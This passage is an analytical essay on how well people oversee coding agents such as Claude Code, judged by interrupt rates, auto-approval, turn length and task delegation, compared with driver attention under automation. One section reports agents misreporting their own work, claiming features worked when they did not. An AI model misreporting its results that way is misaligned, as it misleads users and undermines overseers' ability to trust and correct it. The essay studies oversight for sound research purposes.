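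More interruptions by customers were therefore treated as a good sign about oversight, and fewer interventions by staff as a good sign about the agent. Both conclusions can be right, because the customer figures compare people with different amounts of experience, while the staff figures follow one company's sessions over time. Only the staff figures include a measure of success, but Claude judged that success, and the reported doubling in success covers only the hardest tasks. If staff intervened less on easier tasks where the agent had not improved, the average number of interventions would also fall, which would be less reassuring.

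The two sets of figures may not count the same thing. At an interrupt rate of 9%, 3.3 interruptions would take about 37 turns. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of only five user messages in publicly shared Claude Code sessions. Either Anthropic's staff had much longer sessions, or their "interventions" included more than interruptions, such as corrections between turns.

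*SWE-Together* (2026) offers some evidence that better agents need less correction. The benchmark turns recorded coding sessions into tasks in which a simulated user responds to the agent, and this user corrected better-performing agents less. Real users may correct an agent less because it has improved or because they have stopped checking. A simulated user does not grow complacent after months with an agent, so complacency cannot explain the benchmark's result. The simulated user could not interrupt the agent during a turn, so the result applies only to corrections made after a turn ended.

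Further data could count against each reading of the interrupt rates.

| Reading | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Experienced users monitor more actively | Under auto-approve, they interrupt no more often per minute than new users on similar tasks |
| Users have only moved to auto-approve | The interrupt rate rises with experience within each approval mode |
| Experienced users attempt harder tasks | The rise is just as large among tasks of equal difficulty |
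| Users leave the agent alone too much | Few of the turns they left alone were going wrong |
| Staff intervened less because the agent improved | Staff stopped a smaller share of the turns that were going wrong |

### Stopping the right turns

An analyst measuring discrimination has to find out whether users stopped the turns that were going wrong. As with approvals, the total number of interruptions doesn't show this. Suppose two developers each run 1,000 turns, of which 100 are going wrong, and each interrupts 90 turns in total.

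| | Turns going wrong that they interrupt | Turns going well that they interrupt | Interrupt rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches the agent's work | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 900 (3.3%) | 9% |
| Interrupts at random | 9 of 100 (9%) | 81 of 900 (9%) | 9% |

A rise in the interruption rate from 5% to 9% would be good evidence of active monitoring if the extra interruptions fell mostly on turns that were going wrong.

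It is harder to tell whether an interruption was justified than whether an approval was, because an interruption changes what happens next. If the agent then succeeds with new instructions, it may still have been making a serious mistake when the user stopped it. If the user gives up instead, nobody learns whether the agent would have recovered. Reviewers would therefore have to judge the agent's work up to the interruption, without seeing the user's next message, since an angry reply could persuade them that the agent had been wrong.

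The analyst also shouldn't count it as a mistake when a user stops a sound turn because the agent has already provided enough help. Letting a bad turn finish may not be a mistake either, if the user can easily undo the result.

### How far public session logs help

When users in public logs object to an agent's work, they usually wait until the turn ends instead of interrupting. *SWE-chat* contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories, recorded between January and September 2026. In its Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Together, interruptions and pushback affected 50.2% of turns, so the interrupt rate captured only about one objection in eleven.

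The interrupt rate stayed fairly stable over those months. It ranged from 3.5% to 5.2% depending on how the user and the agent divided the coding. Users pushed back about equally often even when the agent wrote more than 99% of the code they kept. Baumann and colleagues take this as a sign that people who leave all the writing to the agent are not entirely passive.

Pushback, like interruption, can reflect things other than distrust. A language model assigned the labels, and its instructions counted a change of mind, such as a user deciding to skip the tests after all, as a correction. Its labels for whether a message was pushback at all matched the researchers' own in 79 of 100 cases. Baumann and colleagues warn against taking such labels at face value.

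The sample isn't typical either. Developers opted in by installing a logging tool from a company called Entire.io, and about 16% of the sessions come from that company's own repository. If a user stops the agent and abandons its work entirely, the tool saves nothing, so some of the most important interruptions may be missing.

*SWE-chat* rates each session's success from 0 to 100, but these ratings are a poor check on whether users interrupted the right turns. Each rating covers a whole session, and the model that assigned it was instructed to treat an abrupt stop by the user as a bad sign. The researchers read the 50 lowest-rated sessions and found that one of the most common problems was the user interrupting and ending the session before the agent delivered anything useful. Interrupted work would therefore look worse partly because the interruption itself lowered the score.

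The study by Tang and colleagues is larger and focuses on what went wrong. It covers 20,574 sessions, combining an earlier release of *SWE-chat* with sessions that developers had published using another tool, SpecStory. The researchers found 16,118 episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or intended. They counted an episode only if the developer objected in the conversation, so the data exclude errors that developers missed or fixed themselves without saying so.

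This rule makes it impossible to calculate a catch rate, because the dataset includes only errors that users caught. It also limits what can be concluded from the finding that 91.49% of visible resolutions required explicit pushback from the developer. Only 9.33% of episodes had a visible resolution, and the study could not include errors that the agent fixed before anyone complained. The 91.49% figure describes how developers and agents resolved problems that developers had raised, not the share of errors that developers catch.

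The same rule makes trends ambiguous. The number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, which may mean that agents made fewer mistakes or that developers noticed fewer of them. The second possibility is of some concern because in 22.58% of episodes the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming that a feature worked when it did not. Developers who watch the agent run may not catch a false claim of success, which often comes at the end of a turn, and those who believed such claims would not appear in the data.

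Replaying recorded sessions is one way to test whether users' objections were worthwhile. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) built simulated users from 89 recorded sessions, 24 directly from *SWE-chat* and the rest from *SWE-Together*. They then replayed each session with two versions of an agent, one instructed to avoid the actions the real user had objected to and the other instructed to repeat them. The version that avoided them had a win rate of 66.3%, where 50% would mean no difference.

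This suggests that users objected to things that mattered, but the test partly favours that result because the score combined success with how few messages the simulated user had to send. A simulated user modelled on someone who objected to an action will tend to send more messages when an agent repeats it. Kim and colleagues designed the comparison to test their simulator, not the judgement of the original users. They also chose only sessions in which the user had pushed back at least once, so the replays cannot show how many errors users overlooked.

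A company could adapt the method to study interruptions. It could restore a copy of a project to the moment when a user stopped the agent, let the agent continue in a sandbox, and have reviewers judge the result. The reviewers would also judge a random sample of turns that users did not interrupt. If the agent usually failed when it continued the interrupted turns but had usually succeeded in the uninterrupted ones, users were stopping it at the right times. If it did about equally well in both groups, their interruptions had little to do with whether it was going wrong.

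## What the length of unattended work reveals

Users let most turns run without interrupting them, and those turns vary greatly in length. A developer who leaves an agent working for an hour seems to trust it more than one who gives it a minute at a time. Anthropic has used the length of Claude Code's turns to argue that people give the agent less freedom than it could handle. If so, some of them may trust it too little.

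### Sessions, turns and actions

Session length is a poor measure of unattended work because it counts all the time from a session's start to its end, even when the agent is idle. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues found this in *TraceLab* (2026), a study of about 4,300 sessions of their own work with Claude Code and Codex, published as the SyFI traces. Daniel Vaughan (2026) reports from the same data that the mean session lasted 8.2 hours and the median 5.1 minutes, and that the agent was waiting for the user's next message for 92.3% of session time. The median wait was 1.4 minutes and the mean 46.7 minutes, presumably because people sometimes left a session open for hours.

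Turn duration is how long the agent works on one message before it stops for any reason. It comes much closer to measuring unattended work, but as clock time it still depends on how fast the model and the user's computer are.

Actions per prompt is the number of tool calls the agent makes in response to one user message ("prompt" here doesn't mean a permission prompt). It doesn't depend on the agent's speed, but a one-second file search counts as much as a twenty-minute test run.

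In Anthropic's February 2026 study, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January.

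Anthropic suggests two reasons for the fall. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have swapped hobby projects for more narrowly defined work. The newsletter Latent Space noted that the figure rebounded when Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model.

Later figures come from other groups.

| Data | Median turn | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
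|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all interactive Claude Code use, autumn 2025 to early 2026 | About 45 seconds | Not in the main report | Under 25 minutes, rising to over 45 |
| Jellyfish Research, Claude Code at client companies, spring 2026 | 1 minute | 27 minutes | 94 minutes |
| Zhu and colleagues, their own use of Claude Code and Codex, published June 2026 | 38 seconds | Nearly 44 minutes | Not reported |
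| Baumann and colleagues, open-source developers using several agents, to September 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Almost an hour |

The two later figures for the 99.9th percentile are higher than Anthropic's. This is consistent with continued growth but doesn't establish it, because the figures cover different people and define turns differently. Jellyfish Research, for example, measures turns in whole minutes, with a minimum of one, and includes gaps when the agent was idle.

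### A longer tail with the same users

The 99.9th percentile can rise a good deal although no individual user has changed. Suppose a product has heavy users, whose turns last 5 minutes on average, and other users, whose turns last 1 minute on average. Within each group, turn times follow an exponential distribution, in which short turns are common and long ones increasingly rare. If heavy users account for a share h of all turns, then:

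Share of turns longer than t minutes = h × e^(−t/5) + (1 − h) × e^(−t)

After about 10 minutes, almost every turn still running belongs to a heavy user, and the second term is close to zero. Setting the remaining term equal to 1/1,000 gives a 99.9th percentile of about 5 × ln(1,000h) minutes.

| Heavy users' share of turns | Median turn | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42 seconds | 12 minutes |
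| 5% | 44 seconds | 20 minutes |
| 10% | 47 seconds | 23 minutes |
| 15% | 49 seconds | 25 minutes |

The longest turns can get longer even if everyone works exactly as before, because the share of heavy users can grow. When that share grows from 5% to 15%, the longest turns get about a quarter longer, while the median rises by only 5 seconds. When it grows from 1% to 10%, the 99.9th percentile of turn length doubles. An analyst could easily mistake this for growing trust. The pattern resembles Anthropic's, with a stable median and a growing tail.

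Anthropic acknowledges that its user base was changing and that turn duration reflects several influences at once. An influx of new users would probably have shortened the longest turns, so the user base may not have shifted towards heavy users.

Other factors can change the length of a user's turns without any change in trust. A faster model shortens them. Anthropic's Fast Mode for Opus 4.6 generates output 2.5 times as fast as the regular version, so a ten-minute turn split equally between generating text and running tests would take seven minutes. Subagents, which work on parts of a task in parallel, also shorten turns. Baumann and colleagues found that the agent used at least one subagent in 48% of Claude Code sessions.

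Harder tasks and slower tests make turns longer. In the traces that Zhu and colleagues collected, about 4% of tool calls lasted more than a minute, but they took up about 85% of total tool time. A developer who moved to a project with a slow test suite would appear to be granting the agent more autonomy. In one of the longest turns that Jellyfish Research inspected, an agent ran a scheduled check every ten minutes and produced no output.

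### The deployment overhang argument

Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for a gap between the autonomy that models can handle and the autonomy they exercise in practice. The 99.9th percentile of turn duration rose smoothly across model releases, but it should have jumped at each release if better models were the only cause. Anthropic concludes that other factors contributed, such as experienced users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product. On this view, existing models could already have worked for longer than people had been letting them. Anthropic also cites its own staff, who intervened less as the agent succeeded more often on their hardest tasks.

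A smooth curve is weaker evidence than it appears, because Anthropic plotted a seven-day rolling average, which spreads any sudden jump over a week, and because users may take longer than that to adopt a new model or learn what it can do. Later data also look less smooth. Jellyfish Research found that the 99.9th percentile for Opus 4.7 spiked above 150 minutes soon after people began using it. By late April it had settled near 90 minutes, within the previous model's range of 70 to 100 minutes. The spike may reflect the kind of people who try a new model first, or experiments they later gave up.

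The argument also holds only if the longer turns went well. If users let the agent run for 45 minutes and it produced something useless, the extra time would be evidence of misplaced trust, not of unused capability. Anthropic published no success rates by turn duration, but Jellyfish Research found that turns in the longest 0.1% produced about 20 times as many commits as those in the shortest 90%, and about 11 times as many merged pull requests. Long turns therefore often produced work that people kept. However, the longest 0.1% lasted at least 94 minutes, so they probably produced less per minute than the shortest 90%.

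Anthropic then compares turn duration with estimates by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete software tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes, and the median was far shorter. Anthropic concludes that users give models less autonomy than the models can handle.

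METR's figure, the "50% time horizon", is the task length at which a model's predicted chance of success falls to 50%. Task length here means the time a skilled person takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers estimate this time for each task in a set, usually by paying people to attempt it. They then run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time.

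Anthropic gives reasons why the two figures are not comparable. METR tests a model in an idealised setting, with no human involvement and no real consequences, whereas Claude Code stops to ask questions and users interrupt it. METR's five hours also measures how difficult a task is for a person, while turn duration measures how long the agent ran, which varies with the model's speed and the user's computer. In a footnote, Anthropic says it does not try to reason across the two metrics and included the comparison only to explain why its numbers are lower. But it does reason across them in the main text, where it says that together they suggest users grant models less latitude than the models can handle.

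The difference in units could account for much of the gap. METR says that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. An agent working seven times as fast would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, almost exactly the length of the 99.9th percentile turn. The people METR timed were also new to the code, so a developer who knew the project well might need less than five hours for the same task.

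The 50% horizon is uncertain as well. In its revised estimate, METR (2026) put Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes of human work, with an interval from 170 to 729. METR's original estimate of the same model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, was 27 minutes. METR (2026) cautions that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Even if doubled to 54 minutes, the 80% horizon would imply a much smaller overhang than a 50% horizon of five hours. Newer models have longer horizons, but since May 2026 METR has warned that its tasks can't reliably measure any horizon above 16 hours.

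### Whether users trust the agent too little

An overhang can exist without undertrust. A user trusts an agent too little if doubt leads them to keep a task, or break it into small pieces, when the agent would do it well enough to be worth delegating. A short turn isn't evidence of this if the task was short, as when an agent takes 40 seconds to explain a function. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, the most common specific request was to understand existing code (18.2% of messages), and another 12.6% of messages asked for routine operations in Git, the version control system.

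When users do have long tasks, a 50% chance of success may not be enough. A researcher who worked on the time horizon estimates warns that people can't necessarily delegate every task shorter than a model's time horizon (METR, 2026). Some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are serious and hard to detect.

The cost of checking can decide the matter even when mistakes do no lasting harm. Suppose a developer could do a task alone in T hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. Explaining the task and checking the result takes c hours. If the agent fails, the developer notices and does the task from scratch. Delegating then takes c + (1 − p) × T hours on average, so it saves time only if:

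c < p × T

If a task would take a developer five hours and an agent has a 50% chance of success, delegating saves time on average only if explaining the task and checking the result take less than 2.5 hours, since the developer still has to do the task when the agent fails. If explaining and checking take one hour, delegating takes 3.5 hours on average, and a developer who refuses to try is relying on the agent too little. If explaining and checking take three hours, the average rises to 5.5 hours, and the developer is right to refuse. METR's estimate and the turn durations would be identical in both cases. To show undertrust, Anthropic would need to know which tasks people didn't delegate, how well the agent would have done them, and how long the results would have taken to check.

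One user can also trust an agent too little on some tasks and too much on others. They might never hand over a large but safe rewrite of some tests, which would shorten the tail of turn durations, yet leave the agent alone for twenty minutes with a production database, which would lengthen it.

### What experts delegate

Counting actions avoids some of the problems with clock time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. Each user message set off around 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

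The number of actions per message varied with the user's expertise. In a typical novice session, each message set off about 5 actions and 600 words of output, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. Expertise here means knowledge of the task at hand, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. It also differs from tenure, which is how long someone has used the product.

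These figures suggest that people who understand a task delegate it in larger pieces. They also tended to get better results. After Anthropic adjusted for the type of work and other differences, novice sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. This is evidence against the idea that long chains of actions mostly come from people who aren't paying attention.

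Much of the gap in actions between novices and experts seems to reflect the work that experts do. When Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up its five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41), compared with a raw difference of 140% (5 versus 12 actions).

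The remaining link between expertise and action count may not reflect trust either. Claude rated each user's expertise from the session transcript, partly by how precise their instructions were and what they asked the agent to verify. A precise request gives the agent enough information to continue without stopping, and a request to verify the result adds more actions. Both therefore raise the expertise rating and the action count, however much the user trusts the agent.

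Anthropic also examined which decisions people hand over. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The agent took about 8 actions per turn when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions. People relied on the agent more for how to do something than for what to do, which resembles the task-specific trust that Lee and See describe. These figures don't show that the division is well judged, and people may keep the planning because only they know what they want.

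### Long turns that nobody watches

Like the interrupt rate, minutes and actions don't show whether anyone was watching.

Jellyfish Research tried to measure supervision as the share of a turn in which the user was active. By this measure, supervision was low in 9% of the shortest 90% of turns, but in 83% of the longest 0.1%. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because five minutes of typing is half of a ten-minute turn but only a twentieth of a 100-minute one. A person who silently reads the agent's output also counts as absent.

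Human involvement was also lower on harder tasks in Anthropic's data from its public API, which other companies use to build agents. Claude classified 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks as having some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. If agents fail more often on complex tasks, people with calibrated trust might check those tasks more. But Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. People may also check the final result, which these data would not show.

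Researchers who study driving automation can observe attention directly with cameras in the cars. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) filmed 29 people who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had Pilot Assist, which controls speed and keeps the car in its lane but requires the driver to stay alert and ready to take over. Analysts used the video to code when drivers were using a phone, operating the car's controls, eating, grooming or handling objects. The carmaker updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups.

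| Share of driving time spent distracted | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| Between the updates (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| After both updates (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Drivers in the first two groups were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. Within a month, their distraction with the system on had more than tripled. The last group was distracted about a third of the time from the start.

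Drivers' odds of using Pilot Assist or the simpler adaptive cruise control were 10% lower in the second half of the study than in the first. An analyst with only a log of when the automation was on would have seen reliance fall slightly, but the cameras showed that two of the groups were paying much less attention when they used Pilot Assist.

The size of the change is uncertain. The figures for weeks 3 and 4 come from only 1.0 hour of driving with Pilot Assist in the first group and 0.6 hours in the second, and the rise in overall distraction was statistically significant only in the second group. The last group drove more and received training that emphasised the system's benefits, either of which could explain its higher distraction. In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, a summary by IIHS, the insurance industry institute that led the study, Reagan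 said the researchers couldn't be sure that the software changes caused the differences between groups. Drivers may also have switched the system on because they wanted to eat or use their phones.

Eye tracking gives a more direct measure. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, people on public roads directed a median of 41.2% of their gaze at the road while the car drove itself and 75.4% when they drove. During automated driving, 7% of their glances away lasted more than 20 seconds, and the longest lasted about five minutes, compared with 3.6 seconds during manual driving. But the drivers had another task to do, and the car would alert them when they had to take over. Looking away is less of a mistake if the car reliably warns them in time. Similarly, a developer has less need to watch an agent that reliably stops and asks when it is unsure.

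People also leave systems unwatched for long stretches when this isn't permitted. One driver interviewed for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* reported travelling 44 miles on a freeway without looking up while using Tesla's Autopilot. At 60 miles an hour, that would take 44 minutes, about as long as the longest Claude Code turns in Anthropic's study. The trip would look like a long and successful period of use in a log of when Autopilot was engaged.

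For a coding agent, the nearest equivalent to gaze data would be a record of whether the agent's window was in front and whether the user scrolled through its output. This is much weaker evidence of attention, since a window can stay open on a second screen while the user is away. The comparison with driving, where people have seconds to react, fits commands that take effect immediately better than edits that a developer can still review later.

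Long periods of smooth running may teach people little about when to pay attention. In a study by Beggiato and colleagues, 15 people drove the same route ten times with adaptive cruise control. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. In *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), Walker, Forster and colleagues cite this study and note that drivers tend to forget limitations they have read about but never met on the road. They argue that researchers should measure experience by the range of situations a driver has encountered, not by time or distance. By that standard, a developer who has let an agent fix routine tests unattended for fifty hours still has little experience of judging how it will handle a database migration.

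## Why behaviour changes with experience

Routine use may teach people little about an agent's limits, but their habits seem to change as they gain experience. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic interpreted this gradual rise as "a steady accumulation of trust".

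A group's average can rise gradually even when individual users change all at once. Suppose 20 of 100 users auto-approve everything from the start, and after session 50 one more user switches to auto-approve every 35 sessions and never switches back. The group's rate rises from 20% at session 50 to 40% at session 750, although 80 users never changed and the other 20 each changed once. Those 20 may have come to trust the agent, or they may have been tired of prompts when a colleague told them about the setting.

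Four other explanations could produce the same curve without any increase in trust.

| Explanation | How it could raise the auto-approve rate |
|---|---|
| Different tasks | Experienced users give the agent more of the work that they would always have let it do unattended |
| Different people | The people who reach 750 sessions auto-approved more from the start |
| Survivors only | People who distrusted the agent stopped using it and dropped out of the data |
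| Changed settings or product | Users found a setting they had wanted all along, or the company changed the product |

Even if trust did rise, it may not have become better calibrated. New users may have trusted the agent too little, or experienced users may trust it too much. Both groups may also be well calibrated, because the agent works better for people who have learned how to instruct it.

### Different tasks

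Suppose users always auto-approve 50% of routine sessions, such as fixing tests, and 10% of risky ones, such as changing a production database. At first, 30% of their sessions are routine, so the overall auto-approve rate is:

0.30 × 50% + 0.70 × 10% = 22%

Later, 75% of their sessions are routine:

0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 40%

The rate has almost doubled, as it did in Anthropic's data, but these users treat each kind of task exactly as they did before.

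A change in tasks can also hide a real change in behaviour. Suppose the same users then start auto-approving 70% of routine sessions and 20% of risky ones, while the routine share falls from 75% to 40%. The overall rate is 0.40 × 70% + 0.60 × 20%, which is still 40%, so an analyst who saw only the total would miss the change.

If an analyst knows the auto-approve rate for each kind of task, they can split the change in the total into two parts:

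Change in overall rate = Σ (change in share × average rate) + Σ (average share × change in rate)

Here Σ sums over all kinds of task, and each average is halfway between the earlier and later values. The first sum is the part due to the mix of tasks, and the second the part due to changes within each kind of task.

| | Only the tasks change | Harder tasks hide a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Routine share of sessions | 30% to 75% | 75% to 40% |
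| Auto-approve rate, routine sessions | 50% throughout | 50% to 70% |
| Auto-approve rate, risky sessions | 10% throughout | 10% to 20% |
| Overall auto-approve rate | 22% to 40% | 40% throughout |
| Change due to task mix | +18 points | −15.75 points |
| Change within tasks | 0 | +15.75 points |

Separating changes in the tasks people do from changes in how they handle each kind of task depends on how well the tasks are categorised. If "routine" covers both fixing a typo and rewriting a test suite, a shift from one to the other will look like a change in how people handle routine work.

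The mix of tasks in Claude Code has shifted. In a study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. The share spent operating software (including deploying and configuring it) grew from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20%.

These shifts are probably too small to explain the whole trend. The growing kinds of work gained about 17 percentage points as a share of all work. If people auto-approved them 40 points more often than the work they replaced, as in the invented example, the shift would add about 7 points to the overall auto-approve rate. Even if people always auto-approved the growing kinds and never the others, the shift would add only about 17 points, but the rate rose by more than 20.

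This is a rough guide, because the figures describe all users over seven months, and one person's work may change much more as they gain experience. The shift in work could also lower the auto-approval rate. A bad deployment can affect customers immediately, so careful users may auto-approve deployments less often than bug fixes. Anthropic has already sorted sessions by kind of work and has the approval records, so it could publish the decomposition for users at each level of experience.

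### Different people, and only those who stayed

The far end of Anthropic's curve describes only very heavy users. The curve covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026. To reach 750 sessions in those 152 days, a user had to average about five a day.

Those users may have been different from the start. Suppose 10% of people who sign up are heavy users who auto-approve 45% of their sessions, the other 90% are light users who auto-approve 17%, and neither rate changes with experience. In everyone's early sessions, the average is 0.10 × 45% + 0.90 × 17%, or about 20%. The average then rises smoothly as light users drop out at different session counts, and by session 750 only heavy users remain, so it is 45%.

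People who join at different times can also differ, which researchers call a cohort effect. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of weekly users of OpenAI's Codex grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, with the fastest growth among people who weren't software developers. Long-standing Codex users would therefore probably include a higher proportion of programmers than newcomers would. Programmers may be quicker to let an agent run commands because they know what the commands do.

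The same problem affects comparisons between two releases of a dataset. Between April and September 2026, the share of agent-written code in *SWE-chat* that reached users' commits rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. Meanwhile, Baumann and colleagues expanded the dataset from 205 repositories to 707, and the proportion of sessions that used Claude Code fell from 85% to 68.8%. Agents may have improved, or users may have become less critical, but the added projects may also have had a higher share all along.

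Survivorship is a separate problem, in which the average changes because of who leaves. Suppose half the people who sign up stop using the agent, and would have auto-approved 10% of their sessions had they stayed. If the rest auto-approve 40% of theirs, the observed average is 40%, but it would have been 25% had everyone stayed. Baumann and colleagues made a similar calculation for sessions missing from their data. If users had abandoned 10% of all sessions, and each of those were given a success rating of zero, the average rating would fall from 73.2 out of 100 to 65.9.

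Some evidence suggests that people who struggle are more likely to give up. Anthropic found that when sessions ran into trouble, people it rated as novices at the task abandoned 19% of them, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Someone who abandons a session may still keep using the product, but if bad sessions drive people away, the remaining users will be those for whom the agent worked.

Developers who keep using an agent may well have calibrated trust in it. If the agent works well on their projects, they have good reason both to keep using it and to check it less. But a company that based its default setting on these developers would apply their habits to newcomers whose projects the agent may handle badly.

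### What controls can remove

Analysts often control for differences between users by comparing people who are alike in other respects. In an Economic Index report on learning curves, Anthropic (2026) compared users of different tenure this way, using a sample of conversations with Claude from one week in February 2026. The comparison covers use of Claude in general, not Claude Code specifically, and it measures success, as judged by Claude, rather than auto-approval.

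People who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. When Anthropic compared people within the same narrowly defined tasks, such as financial analysis of specific companies, the gap shrank to about 3 points. When it also controlled for the model, the country and the purpose of use (work, study or personal), the gap was about 4 points. Differences in tasks therefore explain less than half of the gap.

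Anthropic says these controls rule out simple versions of the objection, such as that long-standing users just bring different kinds of task. It accepts that early adopters may be more technical, and that people who kept using Claude may be those whose work suits it. More controls of this kind won't solve either problem. For example, two people in the same country may ask the same model for the same financial analysis, but one may have signed up early because they already knew how to write precise instructions.

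The report also found that understanding a user's prompts required almost one more year of schooling for each additional year since the user signed up. The data come from a single week, so the figure compares different users and doesn't show that anyone became more sophisticated with practice.

The gap in success matters for calibration because people who get better results have reason to trust the system more. A gap of 4 points looks small beside a doubling of the auto-approve rate, although the two figures come from different data and no formula converts one into the other.

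Long-standing users also delegated less by one measure. They were much less likely to give Claude a task and leave it to carry the task out, and more likely to work through it with Claude in several rounds. Anthropic had suggested a year earlier that experienced users might automate more, and it says the new result counts against this. The result also counts against a general rule that people hand over more control the longer they use AI, but it doesn't contradict the Claude Code trend, because handing over a whole task in a conversation is different from auto-approving an agent's actions.

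### When a harder task is a sign of trust

A deeper problem with controlling for tasks is that people choose which tasks to give an agent partly based on how much they trust it.

Take a developer who at first asks the agent only to fix tests, and auto-approves half of those sessions. After some months, the developer trusts it enough to hand over database migrations as well. Migrations now make up 40% of the sessions, and the developer auto-approves 10% of them. The overall auto-approve rate has fallen:

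0.60 × 50% + 0.40 × 10% = 34%

The developer trusts the agent more than before, and the best evidence is that they now give it migrations at all. The drop in the raw auto-approval rate from 50% to 34% wrongly suggests that trust has declined. An analyst who adjusted for task would wrongly find no change, because the developer still auto-approves half of the test fixes and there is no earlier rate for migrations.

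Leaving out the adjustment doesn't solve the problem, because people's tasks also change for reasons unrelated to trust. A manager may move the developer to the database team, or the project may reach a stage where it needs migrations. The unadjusted figure mixes these changes with the developer's own choices. An analyst also can't assume that the true value lies between the adjusted and unadjusted figures, since in this example both err in the same direction.

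Data from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, show that the tasks people give an agent can be closely connected to their trust in it. Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* describes a study of developers at 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026. When better models came out, developers first used them for more work of the same difficulty, and turned to more complex tasks only after four to six weeks. Over the whole period, low-complexity messages grew by 22% and high-complexity messages by 68%.

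We would expect such a delay if people test a new model on familiar work before trusting it with something harder. Melas-Kyriazi suggests that developers needed time to discover what the models could do, and that companies needed time to reorganise their work around them. The first cause is close to growing trust, while the second could occur even if no developer's opinion of the models changed.

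Codex users also took on bigger tasks. According to Johnston and colleagues, the share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Many new users joined during that time, so this figure alone doesn't show whether existing users became more ambitious.

An analyst could learn more by recording the tasks that people kept for themselves. If a team keeps a task list, the analyst can calculate what share of the migrations on it each developer gave to the agent. A rise from 5% to 60% would be good evidence of growing reliance, even if the developer approved every step by hand. Adjusting for task is also safer when someone else assigns the work and requires people to use the agent for it, because the developer's own trust then can't influence the choice of task.

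### Following the same users

The most direct way to control for differences between people is to compare each user with their earlier self. In the example of heavy and light users, an analyst who followed the heavy users would find that they auto-approved 45% of sessions both at the start and at session 750, so the apparent trend would disappear. The same check would help with the rise in interruptions.

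*How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) used this approach with blind people and a robot that helps them navigate. Each participant had three sessions over three weeks, so the researchers could study behaviour beyond the first encounter, when the robot was new to them. They note that researchers in their field haven't agreed on how long such a study should last.

Tracing how a person's habits change requires several sessions from that person. Anthropic's 400,000 Claude Code sessions came from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 each, which is too few to do this for most of them. A better sample would pick users at random and keep all of their sessions. Outsiders could try this on a small scale with *SWE-chat*, where 78% of the 589 users contributed more than one session. Baumann and colleagues found that the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more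 than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Tracing individual users would show how much of that rise came from people changing their habits and how much from new people joining.

Following the same users removes only the differences between people that stay constant. Their tasks, their employer's rules and their patience with prompts can still change, and the product changes too. Someone who joined in October 2025 and reached session 750 in February 2026 had gained experience but had also moved to newer models. If they auto-approved more by then, they may have been responding correctly to a more reliable agent.

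Experience and the calendar are hard to separate because they move together:

Time since sign-up = today's date − sign-up date

Any two of these determine the third. A person's sessions in October and February share a sign-up date, but both the product and the person's experience differ between them. An October joiner and a January joiner observed on the same day use the same product, but differ in both experience and sign-up date. To separate these effects, an analyst needs an assumption from outside the data, for example that people who joined in October and January were alike.

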